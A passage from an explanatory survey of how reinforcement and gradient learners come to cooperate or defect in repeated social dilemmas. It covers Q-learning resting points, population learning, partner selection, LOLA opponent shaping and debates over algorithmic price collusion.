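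Always-defect is a resting point at any discount factor. Geng and colleagues derive the conditions under which win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger are resting points too. If both agents play win-stay, lose-shift and have just cooperated, an agent that defects once gains c immediately. In the next round both defect, so it loses b − c, and then both return to cooperation. Cooperating is therefore better when γ(b − c) is greater than c. Under grim trigger, the agent loses b − c in every later round, so a lower discount factor is enough to sustain cooperation.

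| Strategy of both agents | Condition with very little exploration | b = 2, c = 1 | b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ > 0.5 | γ > 0.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | impossible | γ > 0.25 |

In the running example, win-stay, lose-shift would need a discount factor above 1, so grim trigger is the only cooperative resting point. With a higher benefit, such as b = 5, both strategies can be resting points.

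Tit-for-tat is not a resting point, since patient learners leave it for always-cooperate. Learners with γ below c/b leave it for always-defect instead.

Exploration changes the conditions for grim trigger. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas by which an exploration rate of 10% raises its threshold in the running example from 0.5 to 0.57. With b = 5 and c = 1, the same exploration rate also creates an upper limit, at a discount factor of about 0.93. Above that limit, an agent gains by cooperating after a defection, because the other agent might randomly cooperate at the same moment, which would restart a long run of mutual cooperation.

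This helps explain the results of a simulation by Geng and colleagues with b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.999. They started the agents at always-defect and lowered the exploration rate from 1 to 0.01. Over 100 runs, the agents typically moved to win-stay, lose-shift. At that discount factor and final exploration rate, grim trigger is no longer a resting point.

### Apparent cooperation without memory

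Q-learners can cooperate even when they have no memory of earlier moves and so cannot reward or punish each other. Geng and colleagues analyse two such agents that repeatedly play the single-round donation game. Each agent stores only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

Suppose both agents estimate a slightly higher value for cooperating than for defecting. They mostly cooperate and earn 1 per round. Occasional random defections earn 2, which eventually raises the estimated value of defecting above that of cooperating. Both agents then mostly defect and earn about 0, so the estimated value of defecting falls quickly. The estimate for cooperating hardly changes in the meantime because the agents rarely cooperate, so it is soon the higher of the two again, and the cycle repeats.

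Geng and colleagues show that this pattern can persist if the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.29 in the running example. Their formula implies that the agents cooperate in 99% of rounds at an exploration rate of 0.01 and 89% at 0.1. Just below the threshold, they still cooperate slightly more than half the time. Above it, they cooperate only through random moves.

The analysis assumes that both agents start with the same, sufficiently optimistic estimates. Defecting is still the better action in every round, so Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, not to any incentive to cooperate.

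Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found similar cycles when they simulated pairs of Q-learners without memory 100 times at each of several payoff settings. The agents settled on mutual defection only when mutual cooperation was relatively unattractive. At payoffs more favourable to cooperation, they cooperated a large fraction of the time.

### How a pair can leave mutual defection

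Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners with one round of memory can move from always defecting to a strategy that is an equilibrium. Their proof covers self-play, where both players share one Q-table and so change strategy at the same time.

The proof depends on optimistic starting estimates. If b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.6, and both players begin by defecting, the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true value of 0 until it drops below the estimate for cooperating. The players then cooperate after each mutual defection but still defect after each mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two.

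While the players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 3.75. If the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation is higher than 3.75, the entry for defecting eventually falls below it. The players then start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too, so they are playing win-stay, lose-shift. For this to happen, the entry for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 0 and 3.75, and the entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 3.75 and 10.

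Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore a little, provided the learning rate is small enough. They also observe the same change with neural networks. Since a programmer can't set a network's initial estimates directly, they suggest first training the network to estimate action values under entirely random play. Defecting is always better under random play, so the agents begin as defectors, but their estimates are higher than mutual defection justifies.

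The shared table makes the result easier to obtain. If two agents with separate tables are defecting and only one tries cooperating, it loses 1 and lowers its estimate of the value of cooperating. Agents with separate tables need to switch to cooperating at about the same time, and the proof doesn't show how often they will.

Random fluctuations in payoffs can also make cooperation more likely. When an agent updates from a small batch of rounds, the payoffs it sees differ by chance from their averages, which can reverse the ranking of two actions whose estimated values are close. According to Martucci and colleagues, Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn found in 2023 that such fluctuations roughly doubled the frequency of cooperative outcomes compared with learning from exact averages.

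Geng and colleagues calculate that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves them. They studied the effect in a stag hunt where mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets 0. The chance of leaving mutual cooperation or mutual defection falls exponentially as batches grow, but the exponent is 64 times larger for leaving cooperation than for leaving defection. Fluctuations therefore move agents into cooperation far more often than out of it.

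That asymmetry comes from the payoffs. With other payoffs, noise can just as easily favour defection.

### Exploration that never stops

Many simulations reduce exploration to almost nothing, so the agents eventually settle on one strategy. Agents that must adapt to a changing environment may need to keep exploring, which keeps them switching between strategies. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) therefore measures the share of time agents spend cooperating instead of how often they converge to cooperation.

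They predict which strategy will dominate by comparing how easily random variation can dislodge each one. A strategy is most vulnerable in the situation where the estimated values of the two actions are closest. Under always-defect, defecting is better by c in every situation. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap is γ(b − c) − c, which occurs after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. With very little exploration, the two gaps are equal at γ = 2c/(b − c). Cooperation should therefore dominate only above this value, which is twice the minimum discount factor that makes win-stay, lose-shift a resting point.

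For b = 5 and c = 1, the predicted threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.63 at an exploration rate of 0.1 and to 0.83 at 0.2, because more random moves make cooperation less rewarding. In the running example, b = 2 is too low for cooperation to dominate at any discount factor.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested this rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. They rated its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. The rule scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill more than half of all rounds. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation, partly because the agents often spent considerable time with one cooperating and the other defecting.

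Grim trigger almost never appeared in these simulations, although it can be a resting point. After one random defection, two agents playing grim trigger both defect for many rounds, whereas two agents playing win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation two rounds later.

### How quickly estimates change behaviour

An agent can also learn new values without acting on them immediately. Martucci and colleagues introduce a method in which each agent keeps its strategy fixed for a batch of rounds and uses expected SARSA to learn what each action is worth against the other's current strategy. It then moves the values that guide its behaviour part of the way towards the new estimates, whereas a "hard" update would replace them completely.

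To make the calculations manageable, Martucci and colleagues let the agents distinguish only whether both had cooperated or at least one had defected. This leaves four strategies, of which only always-defect and grim trigger are possible resting points. Win-stay, lose-shift is not among the four because it requires an agent to tell mutual defection from one-sided defection. The results therefore don't conflict with Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, where agents could distinguish all four outcomes and grim trigger was nearly absent.

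When grim trigger and always-defect are both resting points, hard updates lead to grim trigger from 1/4 of random starts, because the best reply to grim trigger is itself and the best reply to each of the other three strategies is always-defect. Martucci and colleagues prove that with gradual updates this share lies between 1/16 and 3/4. Gradual updating can therefore make cooperation more or less likely, even though it does not change the resting points.

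The reason is clearest when one agent starts with always-defect and the other with grim trigger. Each agent's best reply is to copy the other's strategy, so the outcome depends on who switches first. Under hard updates, each outcome has probability 1/2. Under very gradual updates, the agent with more to gain from switching tends to switch first, because its values move faster towards the point where the new strategy's value overtakes the old one's.

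In the running example, the grim-trigger agent gains 1 by switching to defection after mutual cooperation. If γ = 0.96 and ε = 0.1, the defector gains about 5 by switching to cooperation in that situation. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* treats all starting gaps between an agent's values as equally likely, and its formula then gives a 90% chance of ending at grim trigger. At γ = 0.6, the defector gains only 0.12, and the chance falls to 6%.

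In one of their simulated settings, gradual updating raised the share of all starts leading to grim trigger from 25% to a little over 60%. They also prove a lower bound for sufficiently patient agents that rarely explore, and this bound can reach 3/8 under certain payoffs. No donation game meets the payoff condition for that guarantee, because it would require c to exceed b.

### Q-learners compared with people

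Kasberger and colleagues compared pairs of Q-learners with people playing the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 25 for mutual defection, 50 for defecting alone and 12 for cooperating alone. The payoff for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and there were four discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the twelve combinations, they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory until their strategies stopped changing. The human data came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants.

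With the standard learning settings, people cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The largest gap was at a discount factor of 0.75 and a cooperation payoff of 40, where people cooperated in about 60% of rounds and the algorithms in 0.35%. When the algorithms explored much more, they cooperated more than people at a discount factor of 0.95 and a cooperation payoff of 40 or 48, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. In most of the games less favourable to cooperation, they cooperated even less than they had with the standard settings.

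People and algorithms responded to incentives in broadly the same way, cooperating more when mutual cooperation had a higher payoff or the future mattered more. But the algorithms needed stronger incentives to cooperate. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that Q-learners need stricter conditions to cooperate than stochastic stability, a standard evolutionary measure, would suggest.

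People and algorithms differed more in their strategies than in their cooperation rates. In the games most favourable to cooperation, 83% to 95% of people's play fitted tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The algorithms often learned win-stay, lose-shift or a strategy that cooperates only after mutual defection. Two agents that both use this last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as the players do halfway through Bertrand and colleagues' proof. Either agent could gain by defecting, so this is not an equilibrium.

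The alternating strategy became less common with extensive exploration, and win-stay, lose-shift became the most common strategy. The learning rate mattered mainly when it was very low. At a rate of 0.05, about 70% of agents in the same favourable games always defected, compared with around 20% at the higher rates.

Some algorithms learned tit-for-tat, although it is not a fixed point of the learning process. Exploration gradually faded in these experiments, so the agents probably stopped visiting some situations before they could correct their action-value estimates there.

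People in the laboratory changed partners between games, whereas the algorithms trained with a single partner. Kasberger and colleagues therefore trained the algorithms again in groups of ten with changing partners. Cooperation fell below 10% in most of the games, so changing partners does not explain why people cooperated more. People also come to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience with cooperation, which the algorithms lack when they start.

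### Pricing algorithms

When the learners are two sellers, they cooperate by keeping prices high, and a seller defects by undercutting the other. Cooperation benefits the sellers but harms their customers, who pay more.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2020 by simulating Q-learners that set prices. As Kasberger and colleagues describe the results, the algorithms often learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one seller cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually rose again. This resembles a cartel punishing a member that undercuts it, although nobody had programmed the algorithms to collude.

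Several economists doubt that the algorithms had learned to punish. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 and 2024 that prices are high largely because the algorithms gradually stop exploring, and that the apparent punishments may be side effects of learning. Lambin's 2024 paper points to simultaneous experiments, in which two sellers change their prices at the same time and each can mistake the effect of the other's change for the effect of its own. The cycles between Q-learners without memory show that agents can keep cooperating through such coordinated changes without punishment.

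Whether agents cooperate also depends on the update rule. Kasberger and colleagues cite work by John Asker and colleagues in which sellers updated their estimates for every price they could have charged, not just the one they chose, and prices quickly fell to the competitive level. Martucci and colleagues cite another objection, by Arnoud den Boer and colleagues (2026), that the algorithms in the 2020 simulations took implausibly long to reach high prices.

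Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations answer part of the criticism, because cooperation dominated at some payoffs even though the agents never stopped exploring. But the agents chose between only two actions, whereas real sellers can choose many prices. Meylahn and Schäfer also note that a finding of collusion would require showing that firms have reason to use such algorithms.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2022) compared pricing algorithms with human sellers in the same experimental market and found that markets became more collusive when algorithms set the prices. This result is less favourable to buyers than the comparison in the prisoner's dilemma might suggest. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition if most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

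Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software spread after 2017. Bertrand and colleagues report that profit margins rose only where multiple competitors used the software. One would expect this if the programs were keeping prices high together, but we can't tell from margins alone whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or had just stopped exploring lower prices.

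## How changing partners and unequal learning rates alter the outcome

Naive learners that end in mutual defection when they train in fixed pairs can learn to cooperate when they train in a population. This can happen because learners meet many partners instead of one and because some learn faster than others.

### Changing partners at random

In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy and colleagues compared fixed pairs with changing partners among 1,000 learners that started with random memory-one strategies. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The learners either stayed in 500 permanent pairs or got new random partners before each learning step. In each step, partners played a long repeated game, and then each took one gradient step against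 the strategy the other had just used.

Over 100 runs, the average payoff in fixed pairs ended slightly above 1. With changing partners, the average fell at first, then rose unevenly to 3, with the whole population cooperating. This took about 100,000 learning steps when the starting probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and about a million when they were spread evenly.

McAvoy and colleagues also divided the population into smaller groups and changed partners only within each group. Groups only slightly larger than two did not reliably reach the best payoff, and the researchers found no simple minimum size. In very large populations, the number of steps each learner needs stays finite.

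Changing partners can also produce more complicated cooperation. In a second game, players scored 3 each when both cooperated, but when only one defected, the defector scored 9 and the cooperator scored -1. Two players who take turns defecting therefore average 4 each, more than the 3 from constant cooperation. Most fixed pairs ended in mutual defection. Larger groups learned to cooperate, and still larger ones learned to take turns and averaged 4.

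In some games, learners don't benefit from changing partners. In the battle of the sexes, the two players do best when one follows its own preference and the other gives way. Fixed pairs quickly settled who would give way and earned close to the maximum. Learners with changing partners struggled to settle this, because a learner that gives way to one partner may next meet another that also gives way. Neither arrangement worked well in a prisoner's dilemma where each player earned 3 for mutual defection and only 4 for mutual cooperation, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner 0.

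### How a few reciprocators draw others out of defection

McAvoy and colleagues explain the recovery by following an infinitely large population of reactive strategies. Most learners first move towards always-defect, because most of the partners they meet don't reward cooperation. A few stay close to tit-for-tat, and after 3,000 steps they have started to draw others away from defection. By step 10,000, most learners reciprocate cooperation and forgive some defections.

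The gradient formula for reactive strategies helps explain why some learners stay near tit-for-tat and why the recovery begins with them. In the running example, suppose every partner is either a reciprocator at (0.95, 0.05) or a defector at (0.05, 0.05). The table gives the slope of a learner's payoff with respect to p.

| Learner (p, q) | Slope in p against a reciprocator | Slope in p against a defector | Share of reciprocators needed for p to rise |
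|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | 2.11 | −0.05 | 2% |
| (0.50, 0.05) | 0.21 | −0.05 | 19% |
| (0.05, 0.05) | 0.08 | −0.05 | 40% |

A defector rarely cooperates, so a learner facing one rarely uses p, its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates, and loses little by keeping it high. When two reciprocators meet, each responds to the other's responses, so a little extra cooperation from one leads to much more from both. A reciprocator therefore keeps raising p even if only 2% of its partners are reciprocators. Learners with intermediate strategies start raising p once reciprocators are more common, and defectors do so last.

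Forgiveness (q) takes longer to return. Raising q increases a reciprocator's payoff against another reciprocator (slope 2.11) but reduces it against a defector (slope −0.95), so q rises only when reciprocators make up at least 31% of the agent's partners.

In a fixed pair, a reciprocator whose partner defects also keeps a high p, but it never meets another reciprocator. Changing partners lets the remaining reciprocators meet. But it can't create reciprocators where none exist, and McAvoy and colleagues point out that a population that starts with everyone always defecting will never stop defecting.

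In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found a similar sequence, from defection through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat, in populations where successful strategies spread. In McAvoy and colleagues' model, agents don't copy one another, and a gradient step can even make two partners' strategies less alike.

### Fast and slow learners

In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, 2,500 learners with reactive strategies each play the whole population rather than randomly chosen partners. They all update at once, each following the average of its gradients against everyone. As in the running example, the cost of cooperating is half the benefit. Each strategy's two probabilities of cooperating stay between 0.001 and 0.999.

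When every learner had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended at always-defect. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population ended close to generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly the highest possible payoff.

In both populations, all learners begin by lowering p and q, because both slopes are negative for every strategy against a random population. Fast learners soon come close to always defecting. The slowest learners have hardly moved by then, because they take steps 1/39 as long as the fastest learners would take from the same strategy. Once nearly everyone defects, q falls 999 times as fast as p, so a slow learner that started with a high p loses its forgiveness (q) but keeps nearly all of its p. If everyone learns at the same speed, no group lags behind, and the highest values of p disappear during the early decline.

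Every learner's q eventually reaches the minimum of 0.001. At that point, the population with equal learning rates has a higher average p, but the one with unequal rates has a higher maximum p. Wolfe and Plotkin tested whether the learning rates or the values of p mattered more from then on. The population that had unequal rates still reached generous tit-for-tat when they gave it equal, sufficiently low rates, and the population that had equal rates still ended at always-defect when they gave it unequal ones. The values of p at this stage therefore largely determine the outcome.

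In the population with unequal rates, learners with high p gradually gather near tit-for-tat. By about step 4,600 they have begun to forgive, and learners that had been defecting follow them. By step 5,800, every learner has the maximum p, and q averages 0.41.

The average q then rises towards 1/2, the value for generous tit-for-tat. As it gets close, some of the most forgiving learners gain by cooperating less, because their opponents now forgive so many defections. The others respond by forgiving less, which removes most of that gain. When the simulation ends at step 25,000, all but one learner has the maximum p again.

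### Which populations go on to cooperate

Wolfe and Plotkin also prove conditions under which a population goes one way or the other after every q has reached its minimum, which they call ε. Let s be an opponent's degree of reciprocity, p − q. The slope of a learner's payoff in p is then

ε × average over all opponents of (bs − c)(1 + s) / (1 − (p − ε)s)².

Opponents with s above the familiar threshold c/b push the learner's p up, and the others push it down. To compare these effects, Wolfe and Plotkin define three quantities:

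- P is the total of (bs − c)(1 + s) over opponents with s above c/b, divided by the size of the whole population.
- Q is the total of (c − bs)(1 + s) over opponents with s below c/b, also divided by the size of the whole population.
- U is calculated like P − Q, except that each term in P is first divided by (1 − (1 − 2ε)s)², which makes it as large as it could be for any learner.

Theorem 1 has two parts:

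- If U < 0, the population reaches always-defect in a finite number of steps.
- If P > Q and every q stays fixed at ε, the population reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps.

Both parts hold for any positive learning rates, whether equal or not.

The proof of the second part starts with a learner at always-defect, whose slope in p is ε(P − Q). If that slope is positive, every other learner's slope is at least as large, because learners with a higher p gain more from reciprocal opponents. Everyone's p therefore rises, which makes opponents more reciprocal and increases P − Q further. This repeats until all learners reach tit-for-tat. The proof of the first part uses the same reasoning in reverse. When U is negative, every learner's p falls, which lowers U further.

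Only the first part describes what happens when learners can change both p and q. If p is falling for everyone, q would fall too if it could, so it stays at its minimum. But if p rises for everyone, every learner's degree of reciprocity eventually exceeds c/b. Each learner then gains by forgiving more, which raises q and takes them off the line on which the proof depends. Wolfe and Plotkin expect that populations in which p rises for everyone would usually end at generous tit-for-tat, but they don't prove it.

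The two conditions also leave many cases undecided. Suppose b = 2 and c = 1, a fraction f of the population plays tit-for-tat, and the rest always defect. If errors are rare, P is about 2f and Q is about 1 − f, so P exceeds Q when f is more than about 1/3. With ε = 0.001, U is negative only if f is below about 1 in 125,000. In a population of 2,500, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee defection if even one player uses tit-for-tat.

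Neither simulated population met either condition when its last q reached the minimum. The population with equal learning rates had a negative U by step 1,900, which guaranteed that it would end in defection. The other population left the line before P exceeded Q, so the evidence that it would cooperate comes from the simulations rather than the theorem.

### Benefits, population size and noise

Wolfe and Plotkin repeated the simulation with different benefits and costs, population sizes and spreads of learning rates, running 25 starting populations at each setting. The narrowest spread gave all learners a rate of 0.2, and the widest gave half of them 0.01 and half 0.39. Cooperation became more common as the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c) rose. Populations with more varied learning rates could cooperate at lower values of b/c, although at some low values no amount of variation was enough.

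Larger populations made the results more predictable. At many settings, some starting populations of 10 learners cooperated while others defected. With 1,000 learners, nearly all starting populations at a given setting ended the same way. A small population's random starting strategies can easily include unusually few or many reciprocators, but these differences average out in a large population.

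Small random changes to strategies can take the place of unequal learning rates. Wolfe and Plotkin gave all learners the same rate and added noise to every update, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05. The population settled near generous tit-for-tat at both noise levels, though strategies were more spread out at the higher one. Unlike unequal learning rates, which can only preserve reciprocators that are already present, noise can also produce new ones.

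By contrast, among 1,000 isolated pairs with noisy updates, 98.9% were cooperating in less than 5% of rounds by step 1,240, and the other 1.1% cooperated almost fully. The comparison is inexact because the pairs had a lower learning rate and a noise level at least ten times smaller. But in a pair, a learner that happens to become more reciprocal can influence only one other learner.

The result for equal learning rates seems to conflict with that of McAvoy and colleagues, whose learners also shared one learning rate but cooperated. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the difference to the short, random meetings in the earlier model, and their noise experiment supports this. But randomness can't be the whole explanation, because McAvoy and colleagues' learners also cooperate in an infinite population, where the random effects of individual meetings average out.

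Starting strategies may also matter. In their main experiments, McAvoy and colleagues drew each probability from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. For reactive strategies, this means about 4% of learners start within 0.1 of tit-for-tat in both p and q, compared with 1% under the even distribution used by Wolfe and Plotkin. The two studies also used different payoffs, and neither isolates the effect of each difference.

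### Choosing partners

Learners can also decide whether to keep a partner. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), reinforcement learners quickly learned to defect when they met at random. When they could choose partners, they mostly cooperated after about 15,000 episodes.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, explain mathematically how this can happen. Each of their agents has a single probability of cooperating and can't respond to earlier moves. The payoffs are those of the donation game with c added to each. An agent plays several rounds and then takes a policy-gradient step. After each round, one of four fixed rules determines whether it keeps its partner or gets a new one at random:

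- Out-for-Tat keeps the pair together only if both cooperated.
- Reverse Out-for-Tat keeps the pair together only if both defected.
- Always Stay keeps every pair together.
- Always Switch separates every pair.

Under Always Stay and Always Switch, cooperating does not affect how cooperative an agent's next partner is. The agent gains by defecting, and Russell and colleagues prove that the average learning process leads to complete defection.

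Under Out-for-Tat, cooperation can pay even though no agent reciprocates. Suppose there are two rounds and an agent cooperates in the first, which costs c. A partner that cooperates with probability y then stays with probability y, so the agent is more likely to keep a cooperative partner than an uncooperative one. On average, this raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by the variance of y in the population, a measure of how much agents differ. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and brings nothing in return. The total effect of cooperating more is therefore

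b × variance − 2c.

If every agent cooperates with the same probability, keeping a partner is no better than getting a new one, so cooperating only lowers an agent's own payoff. Partner selection can reward cooperation only if some agents are already more cooperative than others.

Reverse Out-for-Tat gives the same result over two rounds. An agent that defects risks having to keep a partner that also defected, which it can avoid by cooperating.

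The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4, so the formula requires b to be more than 8 times c. Russell and colleagues mention only the weaker requirement that b be more than 4 times c. The condition becomes easier to meet with more rounds, because an agent can benefit from a good partner for longer.

When the starting variance is high enough, cooperation increases, but the average process never reaches full cooperation. As nearly all agents become cooperative, they become more alike, so the benefit of choosing between them shrinks. Learning stops when b × variance equals 2c.

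The average process leaves out the randomness in agents' moves and partners. Russell and colleagues add it with a Wiener process, a standard model of continuous random movement. They calculate how much each update should vary and use this to predict how the distribution of strategies changes over time. They prove that the model has at least one distribution that stays constant, and that such a distribution can include clusters of agents that always defect or always cooperate. There may be several such distributions, so the starting population can affect where learning ends.

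Simulations with 1,000 agents closely matched these predictions under all four rules. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, clusters of cooperators and defectors formed under Out-for-Tat and Reverse Out-for-Tat, while defection took over under the other two. One starting population had a variance of only 0.05, below the minimum of 0.067 that the two-round formula gives for these payoffs, but still developed a cooperative cluster. Random differences between updates can therefore supply variation that the starting population lacks.

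The learning rate controls how much of this variation appears. When every agent started with a 50% chance of cooperating, raising the learning rate alone produced a cooperative cluster under Out-for-Tat. However, the model's predictions become less accurate at higher learning rates.

### When partners change after every round

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, found that meeting more partners led to less cooperation. They trained 32 agents that used neural networks to estimate action values, with b = 5c. Each agent met random neighbours in a network and saw only the neighbour's previous move. In random networks where any two agents had more than a 20% chance of being neighbours, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser networks with longer paths between agents had less defection.

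These results probably differ from McAvoy and colleagues' because of when partners changed. McAvoy and colleagues' learners played thousands of rounds with one partner before moving to the next, so a partner had time to reward cooperation. Son and colleagues' agents could face someone new after a single round. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, which Son and colleagues explain has much the same effect as lowering the discount factor.

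Mutual cooperation also became widespread among these agents when Son and colleagues let each one use a second neural network to choose partners from the whole population. Telling agents who their partner was could undo this. Mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions when agents saw the partner's identity and only its last move, but rose above 50% when they could see its last 5 or 10 moves.

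Son and colleagues attribute the drop to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Other agents rarely choose a defector, so it mostly meets partners it has chosen itself and needs to learn only whom to exploit. Many agents choose a cooperator, so it has to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it. A cooperator that sees a longer history of moves can recognise exploiters by their behaviour and respond to all of them in the same way.

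### Exact gradients, simple strategies and fixed learning rates

Most population results for gradient learners assume that each learner knows its exact gradient. McAvoy and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by having learners try small random changes to their strategies and keep a change if it raised their payoff against the current partner. Changing partners still led to far higher payoffs than fixed pairs, but some runs stopped short of full cooperation.

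Wolfe and Plotkin's learners need more information because they compute their gradients against the whole population at every step. More realistic learners would estimate these gradients from a sample of opponents. Wolfe and Plotkin do not establish how sampling would affect cooperation, although their results with added noise suggest that sampling errors could help it.

The strategies are also simple. McAvoy and colleagues used full memory-one strategies in their main experiments, but Wolfe and Plotkin used only reactive ones, and Russell and colleagues' agents ignore earlier moves. Wolfe and Plotkin note that strategies that respond to a player's own last move could change what happens after forgiveness collapses.

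Wolfe and Plotkin's model gives each learner a fixed learning rate for life, but Wolfe and Plotkin expect falling rates to help a population settle at generous tit-for-tat. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) suggests studying agents that adjust their learning rates to the dilemma they face. The timing of a difference in learning rates could matter as much as its size. In Wolfe and Plotkin's experiment, unequal rates introduced after forgiveness had collapsed came too late to prevent defection.

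## Learning rules that anticipate the other agent's next update

Naive learners usually end in mutual defection because each treats the other as fixed. In opponent shaping, an agent instead takes account of how its behaviour will change the other agent's next update, and acts so that the other learns a policy that benefits the first agent. Foerster and colleagues introduced this idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning with a rule called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Later rules use the same idea and are designed to fix LOLA's faults.

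### Deriving the LOLA update

Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' payoffs, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in their policies. A naive agent 1 follows the slope of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent follows the slope of its payoff after agent 2 has taken one naive gradient step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂).

The symbol ∇₂V₂ stands for the slopes of agent 2's payoff in agent 2's own numbers. The look-ahead rate η is the learning rate that agent 1 attributes to agent 2. For a short step, a first-order expansion gives

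V₁ + η (∇₂V₁ · ∇₂V₂),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The added part is positive when the step that raises agent 2's payoff also raises agent 1's.

Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives an update with three terms:

- **Ordinary gradient**, ∇₁V₁. This is all that a naive learner uses.
- **Shaping term**, η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁. The table ∇₁∇₂V₂ shows how each of agent 1's numbers alters each of agent 2's slopes. Multiplying by ∇₂V₁ weights each alteration by what agent 1 gains from it.
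- **Prediction term**, η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂. This corrects agent 1's own slope for the place agent 2 is about to move to, without trying to change that move.

Foerster and colleagues used the ordinary gradient and the shaping term and left out the prediction term.

### Why the shaping term rewards reciprocity

With reactive strategies, agent 2 learns to cooperate more only if agent 1's degree of reciprocity r₁ exceeds the familiar threshold c/b. Agent 1 always gains when agent 2 cooperates more. The part that LOLA adds to agent 1's payoff works out as

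η (br₁ − c)(b − cr₁)(x₁² + (1 − x₁)²) / (1 − r₁r₂)².

A naive learner treats the other agent's reciprocity as fixed and cooperates more if it gains by doing so. A LOLA agent can also raise its own reciprocity, r₁, so that the other agent gains by cooperating. The other agent gains when r₁ is above c/b, the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit, and loses when r₁ is below it.

The table gives agent 1's slopes in the running example when both agents have the same strategy and η = 1.

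| Both agents at (p, q) | Ordinary slopes in p and q | Shaping slopes in p and q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05) | −0.05, −0.95 | 3.71, −1.91 | 3.66, −2.86 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | −0.50, −0.50 | 2.00, −2.00 | 1.50, −2.50 |
| (0.90, 0.10) | 0.83, 0.83 | 15.4, −15.4 | 16.3, −14.6 |

In every row, LOLA raises p and lowers q, moving toward tit-for-tat, even near mutual defection, where naive learners are stuck. With a learning rate of 0.1, two LOLA agents that start by choosing at random move from (p, q) = (0.5, 0.5) to (0.65, 0.25) and then to about (0.87, 0.02). After these two steps their reciprocity is 0.85, well above the threshold of 1/2.

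The last row may also explain why LOLA produces tit-for-tat rather than generous tit-for-tat. Once both agents reciprocate, the ordinary gradient favours more forgiveness. The shaping term favours less, because forgiveness weakens the other agent's reason to cooperate, and it is the larger of the two.

At (0.5, 0.5), the slope in p is −0.5 + 2η, where η is the look-ahead rate, so p rises only if η is above 0.25. An agent with a very low η expects the other to learn very slowly, so it has little reason to influence what the other learns.

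### Results with exact and sampled gradients

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents in the same 50-run experiment as their naive learners.

| Learning rule | Share playing tit-for-tat | Average payoff per round (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) |
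| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) |

On the running example's scale, where full cooperation gives 1, the LOLA agents averaged 0.94 with exact gradients and 0.83 with sampled ones. Naive learners' average payoff was almost exactly that of mutual defection, so the 20.8% reported for them can't mean that a fifth of the pairs cooperated. Two agents can respond to each other much as tit-for-tat would and still defect in every round if both start by defecting.

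Sampling hurts LOLA because the shaping term is hard to estimate. For each round, the estimator sums the log-probability gradients of each agent's moves so far, then multiplies the two agents' sums together and by agent 2's payoff. The estimate is correct on average, but it varies widely between batches of games because both sums are noisy.

LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a round-robin of learning algorithms in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

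### The Coin Game

In the Coin Game, an agent cooperates by not taking the other agent's coins. This game is a harder test because the policies are neural networks with memory and the agents must estimate their gradients from play.

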